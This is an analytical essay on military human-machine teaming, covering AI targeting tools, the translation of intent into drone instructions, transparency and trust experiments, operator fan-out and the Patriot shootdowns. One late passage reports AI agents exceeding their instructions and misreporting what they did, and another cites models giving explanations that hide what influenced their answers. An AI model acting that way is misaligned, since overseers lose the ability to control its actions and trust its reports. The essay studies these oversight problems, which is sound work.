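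Armies can make refusal easier. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) describes Eli Talbert's proposals for software that finds targets. The software would hide its confidence score until an analyst had recorded a first judgment, and would ask for a one-sentence rationale. A different person would authorise the attack. At the river, the leader could sketch a plan before seeing the program's, and headquarters could wait for the leader's approval before sending anything to the soldiers' screens. Both steps would use some of the time the program was meant to save.

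### What armed forces use today

Since 2023, software has taken on much more of the mental work in American headquarters. Thunderforge, a project begun in March 2025, combines intelligence with battlefield sensor data to help commanders plan. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that by March 2026 every American combatant command was using the Maven Smart System, a digital map and targeting platform built by Palantir. Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026) cites a defence official who said that generative AI might rank lists of targets and recommend which to strike first, with humans checking the results.

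Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, about one every 86 seconds, and used AI tools to manage the data. Many people can work at once and may have prepared some targets beforehand, so the time spent considering each one could have been longer. Global Security Review argues that targeting in Iran remained a command process in which officers decided what risks to accept. It also reports that a few people can now do in minutes what once took a large staff weeks. Officers can therefore keep their authority but have fewer colleagues who know a target well enough to question it.

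On 25 June 2026 the Department of War (DOW), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, announced Agent Network, a set of software agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the announcement, states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. But commanders may never learn which reports and options the agents left out.

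Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) reports doubts about AI agents. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, a small unit of text, and so must make errors when a task needs more. This objection to agents is weak because they can work through a problem in many steps or pass a calculation to an ordinary program. Oversight is the more serious problem. A defence intelligence security official told Defense One that many offices are starting to use agents and that keeping track of how each one performs is a major challenge.

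The Pentagon has also revised its joint targeting doctrine, which guides how American forces choose and attack targets. It approved the new version in April 2026 without publishing it, and Bloomberg revealed the change on 25 June after seeing internal documents. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report. Under current procedures a human starts each action, but the new text envisages systems in which AI could start some steps under human supervision. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously.

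Wondrasek quotes the doctrine as referring to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and concludes that commanders will now supervise strikes started by AI, with the power to veto them. The quotation doesn't establish this, because targeting also includes finding a target, identifying it and assessing the damage, and a program that sends a drone back for a second look also initiates an action. Without the full text, outsiders cannot tell whether the phrase covers the attack itself. According to Wondrasek, the doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight.

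The evidence for minotaur teams looks different depending on whether machines are giving advice, allocating tasks or commanding.

| Role | What the machine does | Example at the crossing | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Proposes plans or targets, and nobody acts until a human adopts one | The program suggests the ditch, and the leader decides | Yes, American headquarters use it widely |
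| Allocation of tasks | Divides up work for a purpose that humans have set, and people do it unless someone objects | The ditch appears on the soldiers' screens as their position | Routine in warehouses and trucking, but only partial in war |
| Command | Gives orders by its own authority, which soldiers must obey | The program orders the soldiers into the ditch, and the leader cannot overrule it | No publicly known case |

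Air defence has come closest to letting computers assign targets to weapons, since crews already rely on machines to rank threats by priority. Sparrow and Henschke also cite a 2022 news report that Ukraine was using software likened to Uber's, which they take as a step towards this.

These developments support the first premise, that software is improving quickly at the mental work. They do not show that teams led by machines win, because adopting a program does not prove that its plans are better.

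Ground robots are also improving, which challenges the second premise. Wondrasek reports that two humanoid robots built by Foundation Future Industries went to Ukraine in February 2026, but this doesn't show that they can clear a building. If robots learn such work, fewer soldiers will have to serve under machines, but humans will not necessarily make more of the decisions. Sparrow and Henschke warn that the software a robot needs to cope with rubble and confusion could also make machines better at command.

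### Whether a machine may send soldiers to their deaths

Sparrow and Henschke see moral reasons to use minotaur teams as well as dangers in them. If software tracks friendly troops better than people do, a commander who refuses to use it may get some of them killed by their own side. Commanders also have a duty not to expose their troops to unnecessary risk, and a country fighting for a just cause has a moral reason to win.

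One worry is that a machine would treat soldiers as expendable, perhaps using them to clear the way for a more valuable robot. Sparrow and Henschke divide this into two objections. The first is that the machine will waste lives, and evidence that its teams win with fewer losses should eventually settle it. The second is that no machine should decide to risk a human life at all, an objection that casualty figures can't resolve.

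The second objection has two versions. Immanuel Kant held that people must never treat one another merely as means, and it is hard to see how a machine could show soldiers that respect. The republican tradition in political philosophy holds that people are unfree when they live under someone's arbitrary power. A machine's power may always be arbitrary, because a machine cannot take part in giving and answering reasons. A current language model can produce reasons for sending two soldiers to a ditch and revise the plan when the leader objects, but nobody can hold it to those reasons afterwards, as a court martial can with an officer.

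Sparrow and Henschke point out that human commanders also use soldiers as means and hold largely arbitrary power over them. Soldiers arguably consent to this when they enlist, but it is doubtful that those who agreed to obey officers also agreed to obey software. Sparrow asked in the podcast why anyone would join an army to become "fodder for the machines".

The two authors find it hard to shake the intuition that placing humans under a machine's command treats the machine as more important. They add that if it is wrong for machines to tell people what to do, it is hard to see how it could be acceptable for machines to kill people. An army that allows autonomous weapons but forbids machine commanders would have to explain why its own soldiers deserve a protection that enemy soldiers do not. It could say that it owes its own soldiers more, but that would not explain why a machine may kill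 anyone.

Whether a machine's order could carry authority is partly a legal question. A program cannot hold a commander's authority, so the soldiers at the river are obliged to go to the ditch only because the platoon leader accepted the program's plan. Sparrow and Henschke expect that any AI squad leader would still answer to human officers.

A commander could nevertheless give a program authority by ordering the whole battalion to follow the program's assignments until dawn. The soldiers and their platoon leader would then have to follow each assignment, even though the commander had not seen it. The platoon leader could not ask the commander for an exception while the enemy was jamming the radio.

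## Can soldiers and machines understand each other well enough?

When jamming cuts the link between a drone and its platoon leader, the drone can serve the leader's purpose only as far as its instructions express it, and the leader can plan around the drone only by predicting what it will do. Each therefore needs information from the other before the jamming starts.

### Turning intent into instructions

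Before a computer can pursue a purpose, a person or a program must translate it into conditions the computer can check. Most of these conditions are goals, constraints or permissions. A goal is something to achieve or increase, such as the share of the far bank that the drones keep in view. A constraint rules something out, such as flying within 150 metres of the farmhouse. A permission lets the machine do something without asking, such as attack a mortar that an operator has marked.

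IMPACT, a planning system that the US armed forces developed in the 2010s to direct several kinds of unmanned vehicle, let operators do part of this translation themselves. As Barnes and colleagues describe it, the operator chose a play and then set priorities, such as how soon the vehicles should arrive and which sensors they should carry. Software generated plans to fit, and a display compared each plan with the priorities. The operator could then pick a plan, or change the priorities and have the software try again.

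Software that ranks plans this way needs the priorities as numbers, and some of their meaning is lost in the conversion. Suppose the platoon leader wants a supply robot to reach the river "quickly but quietly". The planning program scores the road 9 out of 10 for speed and 4 for concealment, and the woods 5 for speed and 9 for concealment. If speed gets 70 per cent of the weight, the road scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.2. If the two count equally, the woods score higher, by 7 to 6.5. The road comes out ahead only when speed gets more than about 56 per cent of the weight, and "quickly but quietly" doesn't specify whether it should.

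The reasons behind an order get lost too. Barnes and colleagues point out that a commander's intent usually combines several aims, such as taking an objective as fast as possible with the fewest deaths. The intent also lets subordinates drop the plan, or even the objective, if a better one appears during the fighting. A set of weights specifies how much of one aim to trade for another, but not when to abandon the weights. It also leaves out anything the leader did not think to mention. If a neighbouring platoon will be in the orchard at 04:45 and nobody has entered this into the system, every plan on the display may send an armed drone over the orchard and still score well.

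### Confirmation briefs and back briefs

Soldiers also misread orders, so armies make them explain their orders back. Madison and colleagues describe two routines in the US Army. In a confirmation brief, subordinate leaders restate the mission and the commander's intent, outline their main tasks and discuss how they will coordinate with other units. In a back brief, they present their detailed plan, including routes, timings, risks and any extra resources they need. Both give the commander a chance to correct misunderstandings before anyone acts on them.

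Madison and colleagues give the battle of Nasiriyah, in Iraq in 2003, as an example of what can go wrong when units don't brief each other face to face. Units that were advancing quickly relied on the radio instead, and in the confusion an American A-10 aircraft attacked a Marine unit. Better briefings would probably have helped, though a pilot can't learn from a briefing where everybody will be several hours later.

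The same routines could work with machines. Suppose that on the evening before the crossing, the platoon leader types an order for two scouting drones and one armed drone. The drones must watch the far bank so that no mortar can fire on the vehicles, then return because the company needs them the next day. The planning program correctly restates the mission, the purpose and the times, so the leader would find nothing to correct in a confirmation brief.

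The mistake appears in the back brief, when the program displays the search pattern, the battery levels and what the drones will do if something goes wrong. If the link fails for more than ninety seconds, all three will fly home. The program has treated "come back afterwards" as a constraint and "watch the far bank" as a goal, so the drones' safety takes priority whenever the two conflict. If the enemy jammed the link, the drones would leave the far bank when the vehicles needed them most. The leader had only meant that nobody should waste the drones, and changes the plan so that they stay until they have just enough battery left to fly home.

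The leader then tries some awkward cases. The play lets the armed drone attack a marked mortar that has stayed in sight and has not moved more than 20 metres. The leader asks what happens if the crew moves the mortar three times, 15 metres each time. The drone may still attack, because its software measures each move from the mortar's last stopping place, not from where the operator marked it. The mortar could by then be 45 metres from the mark, beside a house that nobody has checked. Restating the rule would never have exposed this, because the same words described both the leader's rule and the different rule in the software.

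All this takes time, and a platoon leader is busy before an attack. An army could go through the awkward cases once for each standard play, well in advance, so that the leader only has to check what is different about the mission at hand.

### Orders in plain language

An order in ordinary language leaves a lot unsaid. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, a robot told to "put a glass of water down" should look for a table, and not drop the glass or leave it on the floor. In 2019 they thought that assistants such as Siri and Alexa knew too little about the world to collaborate on anything complicated. One alternative was Controlled English, a restricted form of English with a specialised vocabulary. Software that used it could help with intelligence analysis in a laboratory after training with an intelligence officer, but Barnes and colleagues worried that it would fail when something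 new came up.

Large language models have removed much of this difficulty. They have enough general knowledge to deal with the glass of water, and they can ask about an ambiguous order before anyone acts on it. In *ChatGPT for Robotics* (2023), Microsoft researchers gave ChatGPT a list of functions that a real drone could perform, and a user typed requests in everyday English. ChatGPT asked questions when a request was unclear, and wrote code for jobs such as inspecting shelves in a zigzag pattern. The researchers still wanted a person to check the code before a robot ran it. Inspecting shelves is also much easier than dealing with an enemy, who moves and can jam the radio.

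Plain language also hides some decisions that older systems required people to make. An operator setting priorities in a menu has to choose how much speed matters. A leader who types "quickly but quietly" leaves that choice to the model, which will usually pick something reasonable, and the leader may never notice. The back brief is therefore more important, because it lets the leader find out what the model picked.

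Verbal descriptions of places also cause trouble. A leader on the ground may say "the tall tree by the bend", but from above the drone's camera shows only a patch of leaves. Barnes and colleagues note that people often explain spatial relationships more efficiently with graphics than with words. For the river play, drawing the box on a map is safer than describing it.

### What the machine should show

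The operator also needs information from the machine. How much, and of what kind, is the subject of the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and other US Army researchers proposed in 2014. Transparency here means how far a machine shows its operator what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. The model borrows from the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and project what will happen next. It sorts what a machine could display into three levels:

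| Level | What the operator learns | Example from a scouting drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's current state, goals and plan | Searching the north half of the box, then moving to the trees |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the limits it is working within | Trees next because of fresh vehicle tracks; staying high because of power lines |
| 3 | What it predicts, how likely success is and how uncertain the prediction is | Finished by 04:52; may miss a mortar under the trees because of fog |

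The reasoning level is useful because the operator may know that one of the drone's reasons no longer holds. If engineers took down the power lines yesterday, the operator can tell the drone to ignore them and fly lower. Without seeing those reasons, the operator would know only that the drone was flying rather high.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues added information about the people in the team to a later version of the model, described in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018). In one of their projects, a simulated supply robot displayed the squad activity it had detected. If the display showed the squad moving when everyone was taking cover, a soldier who saw it would know not to rely on the robot's next decision.

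### The early experiments

The best-known test of the model used a simplified version of IMPACT. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had college students direct unmanned vehicles with the help of software that recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Each student did eight missions with basic information about the plans, eight with the software's reasoning added, and eight with its predictions and their uncertainty added as well. In three of every eight missions, the backup was the better plan because the software had not taken something into account, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

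Participants made better decisions and trusted the software more as the displays showed more information. With the fullest display, they were best at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Their workload did not rise and they took no longer to answer, although earlier studies had found that extra information slowed people down.

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) reports a follow-up with a similar base-defence task. According to Chen and colleagues, who summarised the follow-up before it was published, it treated uncertainty as a separate addition to the display, and people again made the best decisions with the fullest display. Workload stayed level, but this time people took longer to respond, and the operators at the river might not have that time.

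The experiment with the supply robot had more mixed results. People watched for threats in a virtual landscape while monitoring the robot on a small display. They were better at understanding the robot's reasons and predicting its next action when the display included its projections. Adding its uncertainty brought no further benefit.

Another of the Army projects showed that extra detail can do harm. Participants guided a convoy while a program called RoboLeader recommended route changes. Some saw only the recommendation, others also saw a reason ("Dense Fog ahead"), and a third group saw the reason with the age of the report ("Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour"). The reason alone made people less complacent and improved their choices. When the report's age was added, both results were about the same as with no reason, perhaps because it is hard to know what an hour-old report of fog implies. The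 two groups that did worse also reported more trust in the program.

When participants could see information about both routes, the reasons no longer helped, and they made people prone to complacency do worse. So the right amount of explanation depends on what the operator already knows, and probably on the individual operator.

### More agreement, but no more errors caught

Those experiments are about a decade old, and later work has found a problem with transparency. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students each completed 200 missions. In each mission they chose between two unmanned vehicles, with advice from a program that was right 75 per cent of the time. In half the missions they saw how much weight the program gave to each vehicle's speed, fuel use and visibility. In the other half they also saw its calculations and which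 weather and terrain effects it had included.

With the fuller display, people accepted good advice more often, decided faster, felt less workload and trusted the program more. But they were no better at rejecting bad advice, even though the display showed the program's errors. A factor the program had not accounted for was missing from its graph, and a miscalculation appeared there as a wrong number. Overall, the fuller display made people more inclined to agree with the program, a tendency also found in two earlier experiments with similar tasks. In a third, transparency made people worse at rejecting bad advice.

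The results may differ from those of the 2016 experiment partly because the errors were of a different kind. Mercado's participants had to notice that the software lacked a fact they knew, while the students in 2024 had 25 seconds to find mistakes in the program's own work. At the river, transparency might therefore help the leader see that the program lacks information about the platoon in the orchard, but do much less to show that the drone has mistaken a drainpipe for a mortar. The 2024 result may not apply to soldiers, because the participants were students doing a single task on a screen. The 2024 paper notes that studies with experts in more realistic tasks have generally found that transparency improves performance.

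### Calibrated trust

The 2024 result shows why more trust is not always better. An army wants calibrated trust, which means relying on a machine as far as its reliability in the situation justifies. Suppose the drones' software classifies 100 objects, 80 in clear air and 20 in fog. It is right 90 per cent of the time in clear air but only 60 per cent in fog. An operator who studies the video without the software's help is right 80 per cent of the time in both conditions.

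| What the operator does | Right in clear air (of 80) | Right in fog (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every classification | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| Judges every image alone | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Accepts in clear air, judges alone in fog | 72 | 16 | 88 |

An operator told only that the software is "84 per cent reliable" knows the correct average, but would trust it slightly too little in clear air and far too much in fog. The best policy also depends on the operator's own eyesight. An operator who was right only half the time in fog would get 10 of 20 answers right by checking, and would do better to accept the software's answers, 12 of which would be right.

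The 2024 experiment also tested whether a machine can help by reporting its own confidence. About half the students saw each piece of advice labelled "highly confident" if it was 90 per cent likely to be right, or "somewhat confident" if it was 60 per cent likely. When the label was "somewhat confident", they rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good advice, and overall they did no better than students without labels. An operator can use such a label to decide when to check the machine's advice, but still needs a way of checking that is better than the machine's.

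### Instant and delayed advice

People may also need time to form their own view before they see the machine's output. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, showed people a virtual-reality view from a drone flying over dark terrain. As each object came into view, they had about two and a half seconds to decide whether it was a target. A marker on the object turned red or blue to show how an AI had classified it. In some blocks of trials the colour appeared at once and was right 78 per cent of the time, and in others it appeared roughly one to one and a half seconds later and was right 90 per cent of the time. The analysis covers 17 people.

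| | Instant advice | Delayed advice |
|---|---|---|
| How often the advice was right | 78% | 90% |
| People's accuracy when it was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People's accuracy when it was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |

When the instant advice was wrong, people did no better than chance. Weighted by how often each kind of advice was right, people's overall accuracy was about 79 per cent with instant advice and 87 per cent with delayed advice. People with the delayed advice would have done slightly better by always accepting it.

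Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice leads to "blind compliance", while a delay lets people look for themselves first. Their experiment cannot prove this, because the two kinds of advice differed in reliability as well as speed. But the timing explanation is plausible, because we would normally expect people to defer more to the more reliable adviser and so do worse when it was wrong, and the opposite happened. The paper also describes the workload inconsistently, as high in every block in one place and as alternating between low and high in another, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

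The researchers simulated teams by combining the answers of people who had worked separately. Simulated teams of eight reached the right answer every time when the delayed advice was wrong, but only 74 per cent of the time when the instant advice was wrong, because so many people had made the same mistake. Adding more operators is therefore a weak safeguard if they all see the machine's answer first. An army could have each operator record a judgment before seeing the machine's classification, much as Eli Talbert has proposed for software that finds targets. Researchers should test that directly, with equally reliable advice in both conditions.

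### Managing trust during a mission

People's trust in a robot changes during a mission, and those who trusted it to search a building may not trust it with a more dangerous job. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) proposes measuring trust continually and acting on the result. Before a mission, team members would answer a survey, learn how the robots make decisions and where they may fail, and agree when a human should take more control. During the mission, software would estimate trust from people's behaviour, such as where they look or how closely their movements match the robots'.

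If the estimated trust is too low for the task, the robot can try to build or repair it. If the robot is becoming a poor match for the task, it should reduce people's trust instead. The team can also lower the amount of trust it needs by giving humans more control. Webb and Hunt would do this when values conflict. For instance, if a robot watching a building comes across a civilian who needs help to get out, it should pass the decision to a human.

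The proposal is incomplete because people's movements and gaze may show how much they trust a robot, but not whether it deserves that trust. Software that can raise trust on demand might easily raise it too far. Lowering the need for trust is the soundest of the three options, but jamming means people can do this only in advance, by giving the drones fewer permissions.

A computer simulation illustrates how far trust and performance can diverge. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) modelled small teams of people and robots without using human participants. The scenario with an unreliable robot produced the highest average trust, 73.2, and the lowest rate of task success, 33.4 per cent. Another scenario produced the lowest trust and the highest productivity. These results follow from rules Kalluri wrote, and the model matched the findings of real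 experiments within their margins of error for only four of eight factors that influence trust. The simulation is a good reason to measure trust and reliability separately, but it is not evidence that real soldiers would trust an unreliable robot so much.

### What a fluent explanation proves

A back brief works between people partly because the person who explains the plan also carries it out, and a lieutenant who can explain a plan well can usually follow it. In a machine, different software may do the two jobs. A language model could paraphrase the leader's order accurately while the flight software held a conflicting instruction to go home after ninety seconds. It is safer to generate the back brief from the plan the drones will execute, using a program that has no access to the leader's original words. If its description matches what the leader meant, the order was probably translated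 correctly.

A model's explanations of its own decisions have a similar weakness. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A, and justified it with plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. An operator reading those reasons would not have known that the pattern had influenced the answer.

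Explanations can nevertheless lead people to trust a machine. Barnes and colleagues describe a simulated reconnaissance mission in which people trusted robots that were not always reliable, provided the robots could explain their suggestions. They take this as a sign that even imperfect insight into a machine is better than none. It could just as well be a warning about misplaced trust, because the explanations did not make the robots more reliable. Explanations do not always sustain trust, however. Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes a study in which a robot's mistake lowered people's confidence in it even when it had explained its reasoning.

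A machine's report of what it did can also be wrong. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed cases in which its software agents had exceeded their instructions or misreported what they had done. In some, an agent had treated a routine instruction as permission for something nobody intended. These agents controlled no weapons, but the leader's order to the drones could go wrong in the same way. If the model that interprets "keep the crossing safe" also decides what the phrase permits, the drones could act on a misreading as if it were authorised. Simpler software that the model cannot change should enforce the limits on targets, area and time. The unit should also use flight logs and video, rather than the machine's own summary, to find out what happened.

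People misdescribe their reasons too, and soldiers still work with them. A leader can send a corporal across a river without knowing what goes on in the corporal's brain, because the leader has watched the corporal for months and trusts that record more than any single explanation. Soldiers can reasonably judge a machine by its record too. Whether a drone keeps acting in line with an order's purpose in new situations matters more to the platoon than whether it "really" understands the order.

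### A test of understanding

An army could test this in the field. Platoon leaders would give a drone team an order in their own words and go through a back brief. They would then write down what they expected each drone to do in, say, thirty situations that neither they nor the developers had seen. In some of these, following the order's wording would defeat its purpose, for example because children were standing beside the marked mortar or the vehicles were an hour late. Officers who knew the commander's intent would decide beforehand which actions were acceptable. The organisers would then jam the link and run the situations with unarmed drones.

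Such a test would produce two scores, one for how often the leaders predicted the drones' actions and one for how often those actions were acceptable. If the leaders predicted well but many actions were unacceptable, the drones would be usable only within tight limits. If the actions were mostly acceptable but the leaders could not predict them, other units would struggle to plan around the drones. The same leaders should also brief human teams on the same situations for comparison, because armies already accept misunderstandings between people, and a machine should not have to be perfect to be useful.

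Some of the leaders should get explanations from the machine and others only its plan. The testers should plant errors in some plans, and count separately how often leaders approve a good plan and how often they stop a bad one. An overall accuracy figure would hide the pattern found in the 2024 experiment, in which explanations helped only when the advice was good.

Lethal tasks would need many more trials, because a failure rate of 1 in 100 might be tolerable when a drone is choosing where to search but not when it is choosing what to attack. If a drone completes 300 independent trials without an unacceptable attack, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of such attacks is below 1 in 100, at least in situations like those they tested. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 trials, and they might have to start again after a major software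 update.

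## Can one person oversee many fast machines?

A drone that attacks the wrong target once in a thousand missions still needs someone who can notice the mistake and stop it. At the river, two operators do this job, each overseeing six machines. Whether six is too many depends on how long each machine can work alone and how much attention it needs after that.

### Neglect, interaction and waiting

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can control effectively at once. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* relates it to neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again.

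Suppose a drone can search for 240 seconds before it needs new instructions, and giving them takes 30 seconds. While it searches, the operator has time to instruct 240 ÷ 30 = 8 other drones. Counting the first drone as well gives the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 240 ÷ 30 + 1 = 9

Drones also spend time waiting for the operator. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, counted three kinds of waiting. A drone may wait while the operator works out what is going on, while the operator is busy with another drone, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Their version of the formula adds this waiting to the interaction time. With 30 seconds of waiting per drone:

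fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 240 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 5

By the simple formula, each operator at the river could manage three more machines, but by the formula that adds waiting time, each already has one too many. Adding waiting time is a rough correction because it can count the same time twice. While one drone waits, the operator is often helping another, and the formula already counts that help as interaction time.

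In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, accounting for waiting time lowered the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67 per cent. Most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation. Even in a highly automated system, where the machines went ahead unless the operator objected, this source of delay alone lowered the number by 36 per cent. Automation can therefore take over much of an operator's work, but the operator still has to notice when something has changed.

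Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, argue that neglect time conflates how long a robot can cope alone and how long its operator thinks it can. If an operator distrusts a drone and checks it every 60 seconds, fan-out falls to 60 ÷ 30 + 1 = 3, although the drone could have searched alone for 240 seconds. An operator who trusts it too much may leave it for 400 seconds and appear able to handle 14 drones, but each drone spends the last 160 seconds of every cycle doing something useless or dangerous. Perkins and colleagues found that the two most common older models overestimate fan-out.

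### Emergencies and swarms

The formula works for machines that need help one at a time and at regular intervals. An operator with nine such drones has no spare time, so one problem that takes a minute instead of half a minute delays help for every drone after it.

Jamming is much worse because it affects many machines at once. If six machines regain contact at the same moment and each needs 30 seconds of the operator's attention, the last one waits two and a half minutes. An armed drone should come first, but the operator has to know which machine is about to do something irreversible before looking at any of them.

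The number of machines can also change suddenly as some crash, run out of power or regain contact. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through, and viewers had to report its colour. Changes of two or four drones from one clip to the next made little difference to accuracy, but people were less accurate after larger increases than when the number stayed the same. After a small decrease, they tended to report a higher workload than the new number would normally cause. The task was very simple, and software could usually report a missing drone, so the experiment is better evidence about how people attend to drones than about how they command them.

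Another approach is to command the whole swarm as one unit. In *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), the user marks on a touchscreen where the robots should concentrate, and software on each robot works out that robot's part. Marking the area takes no longer for two hundred robots than for twenty. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a similar system that lets the user do something else while the swarm operates on its own.

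This makes it easier to give orders to a swarm, but not to check its targets. If two hundred drones each propose one attack, a person who wants to check every target still has two hundred to check. Hunt and colleagues also note that operators often need access to individual robots to diagnose faults, and they consider it impractical to specify one manageable swarm size for every task.

### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

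The best field evidence comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms for fighting in cities. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They studied their own team at the programme's last exercise, at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021. Small commercial drones and wheeled robots searched a mock town for tags that stood for intelligence, explosives, civilians and enemies.

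The swarm's commander worked in a room with no view of the robots and used a virtual reality headset to see them on a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander launched prewritten mission plans and added orders such as "survey this building". Software usually chose which robots to send, and the robots planned their own routes.

Two people took turns doing the job. Sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Every five seconds, software estimated their workload on a scale where 60 or more counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or 3.1 per cent, reached that level.

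The commander tended to be overloaded when something was going wrong and needed attention, so an average of 3 per cent is less reassuring than it looks. On the day important visitors came to watch, the team tried to keep as many robots moving as possible, and 16 per cent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes were overloads. The longest overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds, on a windy day when the radio network kept failing.

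Both commanders told Adams and colleagues that picking individual robots for a task was far harder than letting software pick them. One said that picking them by hand left them "stuck in the mud", unable to think about anything larger. One commander recalled that the team kept giving orders when the positions on the display were at least half a minute old, and said, "We were flying blind." On a windy day, some drones began falling out of the sky while the display was not updating, and the commander could not call the rest back until the data returned. The system's commands for stopping a robot and for sending it home both needed a working network.

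Several features of the exercise made the commander's job easier than it would be in a war:

- Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours every week.
- The swarm was partly simulated. Four of the 12 shifts used only virtual robots, and on the main days the team had between 81 and 93 real ones, which were not all active at once.
- Other people changed batteries, watched for safety hazards, ran the software that passed on orders and relayed messages.
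- The robots recognised targets by reading printed tags, so nobody had to tell a mortar from a drainpipe.

The workload figures are also uncertain. No eye tracker would fit inside the headset, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload from a model of a different task. Stress also seems to have inflated the figures for physical workload.

Another OFFSET team divided the human work among five roles. According to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), the commander set objectives and adjusted the plan, while an operator directed the swarm. So "one person" in this research means one person giving the orders, supported by a crew. Adams also cautioned in Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research* that the work was not "a final solution that shows everything is OK".

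The exercise is good evidence that a trained person can send out about a hundred robots and keep most of them busy, but it provides no evidence that the same person could judge their attacks. If each of a hundred robots proposed one attack every ten minutes, the commander would have six seconds to judge each attack, even while doing nothing else.

### Pilots with wingmen

A fighter pilot with drone wingmen directs fewer machines but must also fly an aircraft. If flying and fighting take two-thirds of the pilot's attention, a fan-out of nine would fall to about three, before accounting for the time drones spend waiting for the pilot.

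There is little public evidence on how many drone wingmen a pilot can manage. Sampson (2026), in *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen*, reports that in July 2026 the British company BAE Systems unveiled a helmet display meant to turn a pilot into a one-person command centre. The company expects pilots to take on directing swarms of drones. Around that time, the US Air Force also completed its first live-fire test of a drone wingman, Anduril's YFQ-44A. The helmet can show a pilot more information, but its launch is evidence of what the manufacturer expects to sell, not of how many drones a pilot can manage, and a successful shot doesn't show how much attention the pilot had left.

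### The Patriot shootdowns

Having few machines to oversee does not guarantee good supervision. Patriot, an American air defence system, has a crew at each battery and two modes for engaging targets. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a human approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless a human stops it.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

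In 2004, a British board of inquiry into the first case reported that Patriot had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked the communications that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had not prepared them to question the machine's classification.

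A safeguard contributed to the loss of the F-18. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), units responded to the loss of the Tornado by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. The officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

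An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, saying there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thought this was hindsight and that both crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Hawley traces the problem to the origins of the automatic mode. Engineers adapted it from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Its automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, with few points where a crew could influence it. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised against using this mode. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 made the Army complacent, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

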